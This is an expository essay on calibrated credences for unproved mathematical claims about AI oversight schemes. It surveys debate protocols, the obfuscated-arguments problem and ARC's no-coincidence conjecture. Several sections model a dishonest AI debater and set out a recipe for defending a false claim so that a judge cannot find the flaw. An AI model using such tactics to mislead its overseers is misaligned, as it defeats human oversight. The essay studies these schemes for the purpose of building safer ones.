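# Calibrated credences on unproven mathematical claims about alignment schemes

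## What a probability on an unproved mathematical claim means

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Most of its questions are empirical, so answering them requires training a model and seeing what it does. Researchers can state a few of them mathematically, including some about oversight schemes, which are procedures by which a weaker judge checks the work of a stronger AI system. A mathematical question has an answer before anyone proves it. Since proofs can take decades and developers may want to use a scheme sooner, it would help to have a probability for the answer in the meantime, and even more to know whether such probabilities are reliable.

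### A toy claim

Take a made-up scheme. Two AI systems argue in front of a judge about a yes-or-no question. One argues for the right answer and follows a fixed program H, the honest strategy. The other argues for the wrong answer and may follow any efficient program D, where "efficient" means that on a question n characters long it stops within n³ steps. The judge is a fixed program too, every question has a well-defined right answer, and all the programs may toss coins. The claim is that for every efficient dishonest strategy, the honest one wins with probability at least 2/3. With all its quantifiers:

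$$\forall n\ \ \forall x \text{ of length } n\ \ \forall D \text{ stopping within } n^3 \text{ steps}:\quad \Pr[H \text{ beats } D \text{ on } x] \ge 2/3$$

The 2/3 is part of the claim and concerns coin tosses. This section is about a different number, which is how confident someone is that the whole claim is true.

Published definitions look much like this. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the judge to accept a true statement with probability at least c (where c > 1/2) and a false one with probability at most s (where s < 1/2), no matter what program the dishonest side runs or for how long.

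Either some combination of n, x and D breaks the bound or none does, regardless of the date, who has looked, or anything else in the physical world. The uncertainty comes only from what people don't know. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) illustrates how this differs from uncertainty about physical events, using the example of someone trying to guess a computer's output. The guesser can work out the output by thinking if it depends on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, but not if it depends on a coin toss they didn't see. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls uncertainty of the first kind, about what follows from things one already believes, logical uncertainty.

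### Why the probability axioms demand 0 or 1

A credence is the probability that a person or system assigns to a statement's being true; someone who is 80% confident has, in the usage of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a credence of 0.8. The standard axioms ask for three things. Credences are never negative, logical truths get 1, and when A and B exclude each other the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the two. Now suppose A logically entails B, so that B amounts to "A, or else B without A". Then:

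$$P(B) = P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) \ge P(A)$$

$$\text{so if } P(A) = 1, \text{ then } P(B) = 1.$$

Under the rules of probability, anyone certain of the axioms of arithmetic must be certain of every theorem, however long its shortest proof. The toy claim therefore already has probability 1 if it follows from the axioms, and 0 if its negation does. This assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which philosophers call logical omniscience.

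The statistician Leonard Savage illustrated the difficulty with a bet, in a passage the philosopher Ian Hacking later discussed. A person made to gamble on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to obey the theory, even if computing it cost more than the prize. For arithmetic as a whole, no amount of computation is enough. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves that no computable function can satisfy the probability axioms while giving 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. The best available procedure makes a series of guesses that converge on the right values, but there is no way to tell at any stage how far off the current guess is.

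The axioms can be defended as an ideal, since falling short of an ideal is no objection to it. But knowing that the answer is 0 or 1 doesn't help a developer who has to decide this year whether to train a model with the scheme. The developer has partial evidence, such as proofs of special cases or attacks that failed, and that evidence supports a probability between 0 and 1.

Loosening the axioms to make room for that number has proved awkward. Skipper and Bjerring review the main attempts in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*. Hacking required credences to respect only the implications that the reasoner can recognise. This excuses almost anything, since a reasoner who overlooks an obvious contradiction breaks no rule. Daniel Garber restricted the language to sentences relevant to the problem and let "A entails B" have an intermediate credence. But even a small language contains tautologies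 too complicated for anyone to spot, and Garber's version still requires certainty about those. Garrabrant and colleagues raise a further objection that matters more for forecasting, which is that allowing people to be unsure until a proof is found doesn't specify how unsure they should be. Their own theory, logical induction, is one of several formal theories that try to supply the missing number.

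### Four probabilities that sound alike

If someone puts "70% on the toy claim", the number might be their credence that the claim is true. It might also be their probability that somebody will prove or refute the claim by a certain date, that a given person or AI system can prove it, or that the formal statement captures the property people wanted from the scheme.

The probability that a claim is true can be very different from the probability that it will be proved by a given date. Suppose the credence in truth is 0.9, and the chance of a proof within five years, given that the claim is true, is 0.1. The chance of a proof within five years is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Someone who mistook this for a credence in the claim would think the claim very likely false. The date matters because the chance of settling the claim by then depends on how many people or machines work on it and how good they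 are, neither of which affects whether it is true.

A system's forecasts of its own success are easy to misread in the same way. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to give, for each of 100 conjectures, the probability that it would find a complete proof or a counterexample. A forecast of 0.9 is compatible with any credence in the conjecture, because finding a counterexample also counts as success.

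The same experiment includes a clear case of the fourth probability going wrong. Two of the model's answers were correct for the problems as written but did not solve the problems as intended. In one of them, the written version allowed a parameter to equal zero, so the equation imposed no real condition. Three more entries did not state a clear true-or-false question, so there was nothing to assign a credence to. The formalization gap is the distance between a formal statement and the property its author cares about, and it is wide for the toy claim. The judge in the claim is a program, while a real judge may be a tired person whom the dishonest side can flatter or threaten. Even if the claim is true, H winning does not show that training would ever produce a system that plays H.

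Suppose someone has credence 0.9 in the toy claim and thinks that, if it is true, the scheme has a 0.6 chance of working in practice. The chance that the claim is true and the scheme works is then 0.54. A flawless proof of the claim would raise that chance to only 0.6.

### Scoring a batch of credences

Settling a single claim can't show whether a credence of 0.7 in it was right or wrong. One needs a batch of claims to judge a forecaster's calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is calibrated if, among claims given probability p, a fraction p turn out true. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate true claims from false ones. The Brier score combines both. It is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so a perfect score is 0.

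Suppose there are ten claims like the toy one, each about a different scheme. Mathematicians eventually settle them all, and five are true. Ada had given a probability of 0.8 to five of the claims, four of which turn out true, and 0.2 to the other five, one of which turns out true. Ben had given 0.5 to every claim. Cora had given 0.9 to the five claims that Ada put at 0.8, and 0.7 to the rest.

| Forecaster | Forecast for first group (4 of 5 true) | Forecast for second group (1 of 5 true) | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
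|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Cora | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.29 |

Ada's penalty is 0.04 on each of the eight claims where she leaned the right way and 0.64 on each of the other two, which averages to 0.16. The middle columns come from an identity that Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, use to take such scores apart:

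$$\text{score} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Miscalibration here is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave to a group of claims and the fraction of that group that came out true. For Cora that is (0.1² + 0.5²)/2 = 0.13. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's fraction and the overall fraction, which is 0.3² = 0.09 for both Ada and Cora. Uncertainty depends only on the claims. If a fraction b of them are true, it equals b(1 − b), which is 0.25 here. So Cora is as good as Ada at telling which claims are more likely to be true, but she still scores worse than Ben, who can't tell at all. Someone who noticed Cora's habit could correct her forecasts by reading 0.9 as 0.8 and 0.7 as 0.2, but no such correction would improve Ben's.

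(Another common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Ada and Cora both get 0.8. Ben gets 0.5, the same as random guessing.)

The squaring has a purpose. If a forecaster believes a claim with probability q but quotes x, the penalty to expect is

$$q(1-x)^2 + (1-q)x^2 = (x-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

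which is smallest at x = q. Exaggerating in either direction costs points on average, so the score rewards people for saying what they think.

### Why quoting the base rate isn't enough

Ben's 0.5 is the base rate, the fraction of the comparable claims that turned out true, so his calibration is perfect. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) relies on the general fact that the best constant forecast is always calibrated, which is why discrimination can measure what a forecaster adds to it. If a lab can build only one of the ten schemes, Ben's forecasts give it no basis for choosing, and its chance of picking one whose claim is true is 5 in 10. Picking from Ada's first group raises that chance to 4 in 5.

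Ben's number has some use. If the lab will only go ahead with a scheme at 0.95 or better, then with a base rate of 0.5 it would build none of them, and that may be the most important thing to know. But Ben needed the right base rate, and nobody knows it until the claims are settled. Before then, he would have to estimate it from older claims that seemed similar, and the estimate would depend mostly on which claims he counted as similar.

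A constant forecast is also harder to beat than it looks. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 language models 200 four-option multiple-choice questions and asked for their confidence in each answer. Someone who picks at random and always reports 25% would get a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Five of the models did worse, some despite reasonable accuracy.

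Brier scores from different sets of claims can't be compared directly. If 90% of the claims in a set are true, a forecaster who says 0.9 every time scores 0.09, which is better than Ada's 0.16 but takes no skill. Ten claims is also a very small sample. If each of the five claims in Ada's first group independently had a 0.8 chance of being true, exactly four would be true only 41% of the time, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will usually look a little off on a sample that small.

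### Claims a computer could check, and claims it couldn't

How a credence ought to move, and whether anyone will ever be able to score it, depends on the logical form of the claim.

Fix the question length in the toy claim at n = 100. There are finitely many questions of that length, and a program that stops within 100³ = 1,000,000 steps can use only finitely much of its own code, so a finite computation could check every case. Horvitz and Klein (2013), in *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth*, worked out how belief should grow during a search of this sort, for a program that looks for counterexamples to a statement in propositional logic. If p is the credence before the search and r is the chance that a false claim would have survived the search so far, Bayes' rule gives

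$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{no counterexample yet}) = \frac{p}{p + r(1-p)}.$$

If the starting credence p is 0.5 and a false claim would have a single counterexample, equally likely to be anywhere, then searching half the cases without finding one gives r = 0.5 and raises the credence to 0.67. Searching nine tenths raises it to 0.91. If a false claim would have ten counterexamples, searching half the cases is enough for 0.999. The credence therefore depends heavily on a guess about how common counterexamples would be. For an oversight scheme, the cautious guess is "very rare", since a clever adversary needs only one. There are 2^1,000,000 programs a million bits long, a number with about 301,000 digits, and no search will cover a noticeable fraction of them, so searching barely changes the credence even though the claim is checkable in principle.

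When n ranges over all lengths again, the statement is what logicians call Π₁, a claim that every whole number passes some test a computer can carry out. One failure refutes it, but a search alone can never prove it, because any finite number of passes leaves infinitely many cases unchecked. Proving it requires an argument that covers all lengths at once. Without such a proof, a credence has to rest on other evidence, such as proofs of related claims or a heuristic reason why the bound should hold.

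Some claims may never be settled. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent list of axioms that a computer can enumerate, and that is strong enough for arithmetic, leaves some arithmetical statements independent, meaning that the axioms can neither prove nor refute them. If the toy claim were independent of Peano arithmetic, it would have to be true. If it were false, it would have a counterexample that a finite computation could check. Peano arithmetic can verify any finite computation, so it could refute the claim, and the claim would not be independent.

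Looser versions of the claim lack this protection. Suppose we claimed only that, for each efficient strategy, H wins from some question length onwards. No single defeat would refute this, because H could still win on all longer questions. Such a claim could be false without having a refutation, or true without having a proof.

The two-line derivation above does not apply to an independent claim, because the axioms entail neither the claim nor its negation, and they permit any credence between 0 and 1. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) reports that in logical induction, the credence in such a claim converges, with unlimited thinking time, to a value strictly between 0 and 1. One natural-looking extra rule sets the credence in "every number passes" equal to the limit of the credences in "the first k numbers all pass"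 as k grows. Mercier and colleagues show that adding this rule to the usual axioms forces credence 1 in every truth of arithmetic and 0 in every falsehood, including those that cannot be proved or disproved.

A Brier score can be computed only after a claim is settled, and a claim that is independent of the accepted axioms is never settled unless mathematicians agree on stronger axioms that decide it. A track record built from settled conjectures contains no such claims, and a forecaster who gives a credence on an open conjecture usually can't tell whether it is independent.

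## Debate: what is proved and what is open about one oversight scheme

The toy claim about H and D is a simplified version of the claims researchers have been proving since 2018 about a scheme called debate. In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge, usually a person, and training rewards the system the judge picks. The hope is that a person who can't find or even check an answer could still tell which side won the argument. Researchers have proved several properties of debate, though one published theorem was false as first stated. A few questions that looked open in the summer of 2026 had been answered by November.

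### The 2018 theorem

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the debate game in *AI safety via debate*. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a judge picks the winner. The proposal depends on their central claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which they regarded as an empirical matter to be tested in each setting. They proved the narrower result that, for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps gives the right answer.

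"Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n³. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps.

The proof adds one turn at a time. Write H for the judge's verdict, with 1 for yes. A judge working alone computes H(q) and can handle only questions that are easy to answer. If one debater, Alice, may offer a piece of evidence x, the answer is yes when some x makes H(q, x) = 1, which covers questions whose answers are easy to check. If her opponent Bob may then reply with y, Alice wins only if she has an x that survives every reply. With more turns the condition becomes

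$$\exists x_0\ \forall x_1\ \exists x_2\ \forall x_3 \cdots\ H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = 1.$$

A textbook result shows that every PSPACE problem has this form, with polynomially many turns and an H that runs in polynomial time. An optimal Alice wins exactly when the formula is true, which completes the proof.

For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2^1000 and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is also wrong, and Bob names a half whose count is wrong. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and so on. After 1,000 rounds a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge therefore does only some additions and one primality test to evaluate a claim about 2^1000 numbers.

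But Bob has to know which half contains the lie, so he has to be able to count the primes himself. The theorem allows this because it puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. Irving and colleagues called their complexity results analogies, and didn't expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

With the same unlimited debaters, the judge needs to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes out every step of the judge's computation and Bob points to one step that is wrong. The judge looks only at that step. If a circuit with m logic gates could do the judging, the judge reads at most log₂(m) + 3 bits. For a question of n = 1 million bits, this limit is about 23 bits if the circuit has n gates and 43 if it has n².

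### Debaters with limited computing power

In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the model so that the honest side needs only polynomial time, while the dishonest side still has unlimited computing time. They also added an oracle, a black box that returns a human judgement on any question put to it. The judge queries the oracle by asking a real person, while a debater does so by predicting what a person would say.

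In this model, debate can verify any computation of T steps with a number of human judgements that doesn't grow with T. Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob points to a supposed mistake, and the judge checks that location. The honest side does work proportional to T log T and always wins. The theorem needs cross-examination, in which the judge and the debaters can question separate copies of a debater that haven't seen the rest of the exchange, so a lying debater has to keep its copies' answers consistent.

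People don't always give the same judgement, so a second version lets the oracle answer at random, with some probability of yes for each question. This version has a condition. Suppose M is the procedure that the debaters carry out, O is the oracle, and O′ is any other oracle. M is K-Lipschitz if, on every input x,

$$\bigl|\Pr[M^{O}(x)=1]-\Pr[M^{O'}(x)=1]\bigr| < K\cdot \sup_z \bigl|\Pr[O(z)=1]-\Pr[O'(z)=1]\bigr|.$$

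The condition is that if the probability of each human judgement changes by at most 1 percentage point, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K percentage points. When this holds, the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5, and repeating the debate widens the gap.

The number of human judgements is called "constant", but it is proportional to K² and can be large. In the published protocol, the judge settles a disputed step by drawing 192d² log 100 samples, where d is 150K rounded up. With K = 1 and a natural logarithm, that is about 20 million human judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked a version of this theorem, with different constants, in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step of a proof. That leaves very little doubt about the theorem, but anyone planning to use it must still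 guess whether K is small for real tasks.

The theorem also requires Alice to write out her arguments in full, in steps that a person could check given enough time. It doesn't cover the prime-counting debate, because nobody can write out 2^1000 checks.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Capable debaters may not always be able to find the weak point of an enormous argument without writing the whole argument out. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes human debaters who argued about physics problems before judges who had passed a screening test for attentiveness and critical reasoning but had failed at least one easy physics question. The dishonest debater could often build an argument whose conclusion both debaters knew to be false, although neither could find the faulty step. This is known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

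Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two primes. Efficient tests show that it has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater who wants to deny this picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, and therefore none at all. The honest debater knows that one of the premises is false but can't say which without learning something about the factors. Splitting the ranges further leads to the same difficulty. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this trick to work, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that finding factors is far harder than proving a primality test correct. No such explanation was available for the physics arguments.

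They also gave a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that is 50% likely to be true, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, namely "A implies F" if A is true and "A" otherwise. The debater then defends each claim with two more. For A, these are "B implies A" and "(B implies A) implies A", where B is another 50% statement. If A is true, both hold. If A is false, exactly one fails, and which one depends on B. Each level doubles the number of claims and leaves exactly one of them false. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims, each true with probability 1,023/1,024.

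### A thousand calibrated subclaims and a false conclusion

Round this off to 1,000 subclaims, all of which have to hold for the conclusion to follow. Someone who knows that one is false, and has no idea which, should give each a credence of 0.999. Those credences are perfectly calibrated, since 999 out of 1,000 turn out true. But the credence of 0.999 in each step doesn't determine how likely the whole argument is to be sound:

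| How the flaws are distributed | Credence in each subclaim | Probability that all 1,000 hold |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one flaw, in a random place | 0.999 | 0 |
| Each subclaim fails independently | 0.999 | 0.37 |
| All the subclaims fail together, or none does | 0.999 | 0.999 |

In general, if the subclaims have credences p₁, p₂ and so on, the laws of probability imply only that

$$\max\Bigl(0,\ 1-\sum_i (1-p_i)\Bigr)\ \le\ P(\text{all hold})\ \le\ \min_i p_i.$$

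A thousand doubts of 0.001 add up to 1, so the lower limit is 0.

The Brier score doesn't reveal the problem. In the case with exactly one flaw, forecasting 0.999 for every subclaim scores about 0.001, which looks very good. But like Ben's constant forecast, it has no discrimination, and finding the flaw requires discrimination.

Spot checks, like a partial search for a single counterexample, help little. If a judge starts with credence 0.5 that the argument is sound and otherwise expects one flaw, checking 100 random subclaims and finding no flaw raises the credence to only 0.53.

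Honest arguments have a related problem. In physics examples that Barnes and Christiano had partly written out, the debaters' largest disagreement about any final subclaim was roughly 100% against 96% confidence. A judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of such a subclaim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

The separate credences don't show how the subclaims depend on one another. Barnes and Christiano's rules allowed for some of this dependence by making answers conditional on earlier ones. A debater who knows that A and B can't both be true, but not which is false, can give A 50% and then give B 0% assuming A is true.

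An experiment, backed by an informal argument, led them to conclude that their earlier hope for debate had been "overly optimistic". They argued that if debaters have polynomial computing power, one can trust only conclusions in the class MA, meaning those with a proof short enough to write out and check with a randomized algorithm. The 2018 theorem remained true, but people could no longer assume a similar result for debaters with limited computing power.

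### Asking one debater for probabilities

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, June 2025) announced a protocol in which Bob has to give sensible probabilities but no longer has to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the full analysis. The debate goes as follows.

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
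2. Alice declares Bob's latest probability too high, too low or about right, and splits the current claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a joint distribution over the subclaims, that is, a probability for each of the 2^q combinations of true and false.
4. This distribution implies a new probability for the current claim. If it has moved from the old one in the direction Alice named, she wins the difference, multiplied by a stake. If it has moved the other way, she loses it.
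5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2 with higher stakes. After d rounds of splitting, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's distribution.

If an obfuscated argument has ten subclaims and neither side knows which one is false, Bob can report that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be it. This gives each subclaim a 0.9 probability of being true and the conclusion a probability of 0, so Alice has no inconsistency to bet on. If she bets that 0.9 is too low for one of the subclaims, she has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, so her expected gain is zero. Bob breaks even on average without knowing where the flaw is because his distribution covers how the subclaims depend on one another.

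He could give the same answer to a sound argument, though. If all ten steps are true, he can shave 0.1 off each one and declare the conclusion false. He is then wrong by 1 about the conclusion and by only 0.1 about each step, so Alice can collect very little at the next level. To exclude this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the argument to be stable. Let z be the list of correct answers to the subclaims and z′ a list drawn from some joint distribution. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every joint distribution,

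$$\Pr[z'_i \neq z_i] \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

Suppose the claim is that most studies find a drug effective, and two thirds of them do. Reversing the majority means overturning a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. Someone who overturns a random quarter of the favourable studies doubts each by only ε = 1/4 but reverses the conclusion with certainty, so ρ = 4. For a chain of 1,000 steps that must all hold, ρ = 1,000.

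An earlier preprint defined this stability condition incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem, according to a footnote in the July 2026 version. The earlier definition used conditional probabilities, where the corrected one uses the separate probability of each subclaim. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake, fixed it and joined as co-authors. A reader who gave the original theorem a credence near 1 because it had a proof would have been wrong about that statement, although a similar one is true.

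According to *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, the old version in the 2025 preprint had another weakness, because it obtained stability by a majority vote over pieces of evidence that had to be independent, and the protocol couldn't verify that they were. The post's author doesn't work on debate and had not had the argument checked. The new definition covers every joint distribution, including those with correlated errors.

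### How accurate the estimator has to be

The corrected theorem has two halves. If Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is ρ-stable, honesty earns her an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. In the other direction, for every strategy Alice might adopt, Bob has a reply that limits her average payoff to

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is right}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta,$$

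where η is an error term that Bob can shrink by computing more. This half doesn't assume stability. An unstable argument can make an honest Alice lose, but it doesn't help a dishonest one.

Bob's probabilities don't have to be close to the truth, which would be 0 or 1 for each subclaim. They have to be indistinguishable from it by Alice. Let x be a case drawn from the training questions, h(x) Bob's distribution, and f any test with values between −1 and 1 that Alice could carry out with a little extra computation. Then

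$$\Bigl|\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim \text{truth}}\bigl[f(x,z,h(x))\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim h(x)}\bigl[f(x,z,h(x))\bigr]\ \Bigr| < \delta .$$

For instance, f might equal 1 when Alice would choose the third subclaim, Bob has given it 0.9, and it is true. The condition then requires that about 90% of the third subclaims that Alice would choose and Bob has given 0.9 are true. Bob has to be calibrated on every group of cases that Alice knows how to pick out, not just on the whole batch. Ben, who gave 0.5 to every claim, would pass if Alice couldn't tell the true claims from the false ones either, but would fail if she could.

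The proof permits only a tiny error. If ρ = 4, d = 5 and the aim is for Alice to be right on at least 95% of questions, the proof uses η = 0.01/4⁶, about 0.0000024, and δ = η/(2d + 1), about 0.0000002. These values are so small because an honest Alice is guaranteed a payoff of only 1/4,096, so even a small exploitable bias in Bob's numbers could give lying a higher payoff. With these settings, Alice's arguments must also be answerable and stable, each on all but about 2.4 questions in a million.

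The bound on the size of the circuit that computes Bob's strategy is proportional to q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η². With q = 10, the factor 2^(3q) is about a billion, and the factor 1/η² is about 170 billion. This is an upper bound, and a good estimator might need a much smaller circuit. The proof shows only that such a Bob exists. It constructs him by gradient descent, a method of repeated small corrections, but each correction uses the true answers, so nobody could run the procedure, and real training would have to find him some other way.

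### A protocol that needs no credences

The guarantee holds only on average over a distribution of questions, so a particular verdict can still be wrong. In July 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote, "We believe such an average-case analysis is necessary", and listed a formal version of that belief as an open question. By October, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) had proved that average-case analysis isn't necessary for the problems the July protocol covers. All four authors had also worked on the July paper.

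In the new protocol, Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states whether each is true. Bob then computes how sensitive the conclusion is to her answers. He finds nonnegative weights t₁ to t_q with the smallest possible total such that every set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion has a combined weight of at least 1. This smallest total is called the fractional block sensitivity, and it equals the ρ of the stability condition. If it exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a person judges the last one.

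If Alice's claim is false, correcting all her wrong answers would change the conclusion, so they have a total weight of at least 1. Bob therefore lands on one of them with probability

$$\frac{\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}} t_i}{\sum_i t_i}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\rho}.$$

Over d levels, he catches Alice with probability at least 1/ρ^d. Suppose that at each level she cites 99 papers, says that 66 support her, and lets the majority decide. Overturning the majority takes 17 reversals, so each supporting paper gets a weight of 1/17 and the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. If she claimed only 50 supporting papers, one reversal would overturn the majority and the sensitivity would be 50. With ρ = 4 and five levels, one run exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/1,024, and about 3,100 runs raise that bound to 95%. Checking everything would require reading 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, final subclaims.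 An honest Alice whose arguments stay within the limit never loses, so one loss is enough to reject her claim.

Bob doesn't need an opinion on whether any subclaim is true, and the same strategy works for him whatever strategy Alice uses. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, his winning strategy depends on Alice's.

Li and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the number of queries within their model. To be right with probability at least 1 − ε, the judge needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d queries to human judgement, even with help from an honest Bob and the whole argument in view. This is because reversing some set of final answers would change the verdict, but m queries include an answer from that set with probability at most m/ρ^d. If they include none, the judge cannot tell the true case from the false one. For arguments in which every step must hold, ρ equals the number of steps, so there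 is no shortcut. The proof assumes that the final questions are all different and that human judgement is a black box.

Whether an oversight scheme needs two debaters depends on the mathematical model. In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed out that the classical results about checking a single powerful prover fail when the computation consults a black box, and used competition between two provers to get round this. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) showed that one prover is enough if the black box is a low-degree polynomial, or if the computation would give the same result with a small fraction of the black box's answers wrong. This doesn't contradict the earlier results, because it assumes more about the black box or the computation.

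### When the judge is wrong

All the guarantees so far treat human judgement as the standard of truth, allowing at most for some random variation. In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked whether debate could cope with an oracle that gives wrong answers to some questions. Geoffrey Irving has since warned that systematic human bias can make the judgements that debate is meant to extend unsafe to begin with. One of his examples is using oversight schemes to check automated safety research, where people like to be optimistic that a new scheme will work.

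Earlier theorems mostly showed that a winning honest strategy exists. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied misjudgements during training. They asked whether debaters who don't know the judge's standards can learn to answer correctly from the verdicts, and counted the debaters' wrong answers. For every constant d above 1 (unrelated to the depth of an argument), they found problems on which the best deterministic learner makes d mistakes in total if the judge never errs. If the judge errs in k rounds, every learner makes at least a constant times d·k mistakes on these problems. With d = 10 and k = 50, that is on the order of 500. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct label after each guess, 50 corrupted labels add only about 50 mistakes, plus a term that grows more slowly.

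These lower bounds rule out a guarantee that the debaters' error rate will always settle near the judge's. They apply to particular problems, so they don't show that debate is this fragile in general. In the same model, Lechner and colleagues found problems that opposing debaters can't learn but cooperating ones learn after a constant number of mistakes. The usual argument for making debaters compete assumes a known judge, and it doesn't carry over to a model where they must learn what the judge will accept.

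### Open claims that a predictor could be asked about

The researchers described their hopes and beliefs, but none of these papers gives a numerical credence for an open problem, so it is impossible to compute a Brier score for the expectations that failed. In July 2026, for example, the published belief suggested a low probability that the problems covered by prover-estimator debate had a protocol with a guarantee for every question. A credence of 0.4 would get a very different score from one of 0.05, but nobody knows what number the researchers would have given.

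Open problems in papers are often stated too loosely to be given a credence. One from 2023 is whether there is a class of computations that debate can verify when the oracle errs on a limited set of questions. The literal answer is yes, because a computation that never consults the oracle qualifies. The statements below are more precise, though some still leave something unspecified.

| Claim | What is known in December 2026 |
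|---|---|
| Some protocol handles problems that have only unstable decompositions, at a cost well below checking the whole argument, if Bob can solve whatever Alice can. | False if the protocol can only query human judgement as a black box. Open if it can exploit Alice's limited computing power or some structure in the judgements. |
| When both debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge who reads on the order of log n bits can still decide every problem that such a debate can decide. | Proved for unlimited debaters only. |
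| Some problem in NP forces the judge to read at least log₂(n) + 6 bits, even with unlimited debaters. | Open. A proof would show that the problem needs circuits with at least 8n gates. The best bound known for any explicit problem is about 5n. |
| In prover-estimator debate with ρ fixed, Bob's circuit must grow exponentially with the number of subclaims q. | The known construction grows this way. No matching lower bound exists. |
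| Debate verifies every computation in class C when the judge errs on a random 1% of questions. | Open, and without a truth value until someone specifies C. |

The record of about 5n gates, which bears on the claim about reading log₂(n) + 6 bits, has stood since 2002. Its age is evidence that such bounds are hard to prove, but very weak evidence about whether they hold.

Claims that a protocol exists are easier to prove than to refute, because a proof needs only one working protocol, while a refutation has to rule out every possible one. Li and colleagues managed a refutation only because the black-box assumption limits what a protocol can do. A predictor that counted how such questions had been settled so far would therefore find mostly proofs that a protocol exists. It would also have to allow for mistakes in the proofs. Of the main theorems of 2018, 2023 and 2025 about what debate can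 verify, one was false as first stated. Three theorems are far too few for a base rate, and other researchers have had little time to check the results from the second half of 2026 for errors.

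## The no-coincidence conjecture and heuristic estimates

Debate relies on two AI systems to expose each other's mistakes. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes instead to examine a single system's inner workings and estimate how often it would do something catastrophic. This plan depends on the belief that surprising mathematical facts have reasons, which ARC has stated as a precise conjecture. ARC has also worked on a general method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements.

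### A conjecture about circuits

The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that whenever something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, we would expect to find an explanation, though perhaps not a proof. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this idea into a statement that is either true or false.

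The statement concerns circuits that turn 3n input bits into 3n output bits. The circuits are reversible, so different inputs always give different outputs. A circuit C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros.

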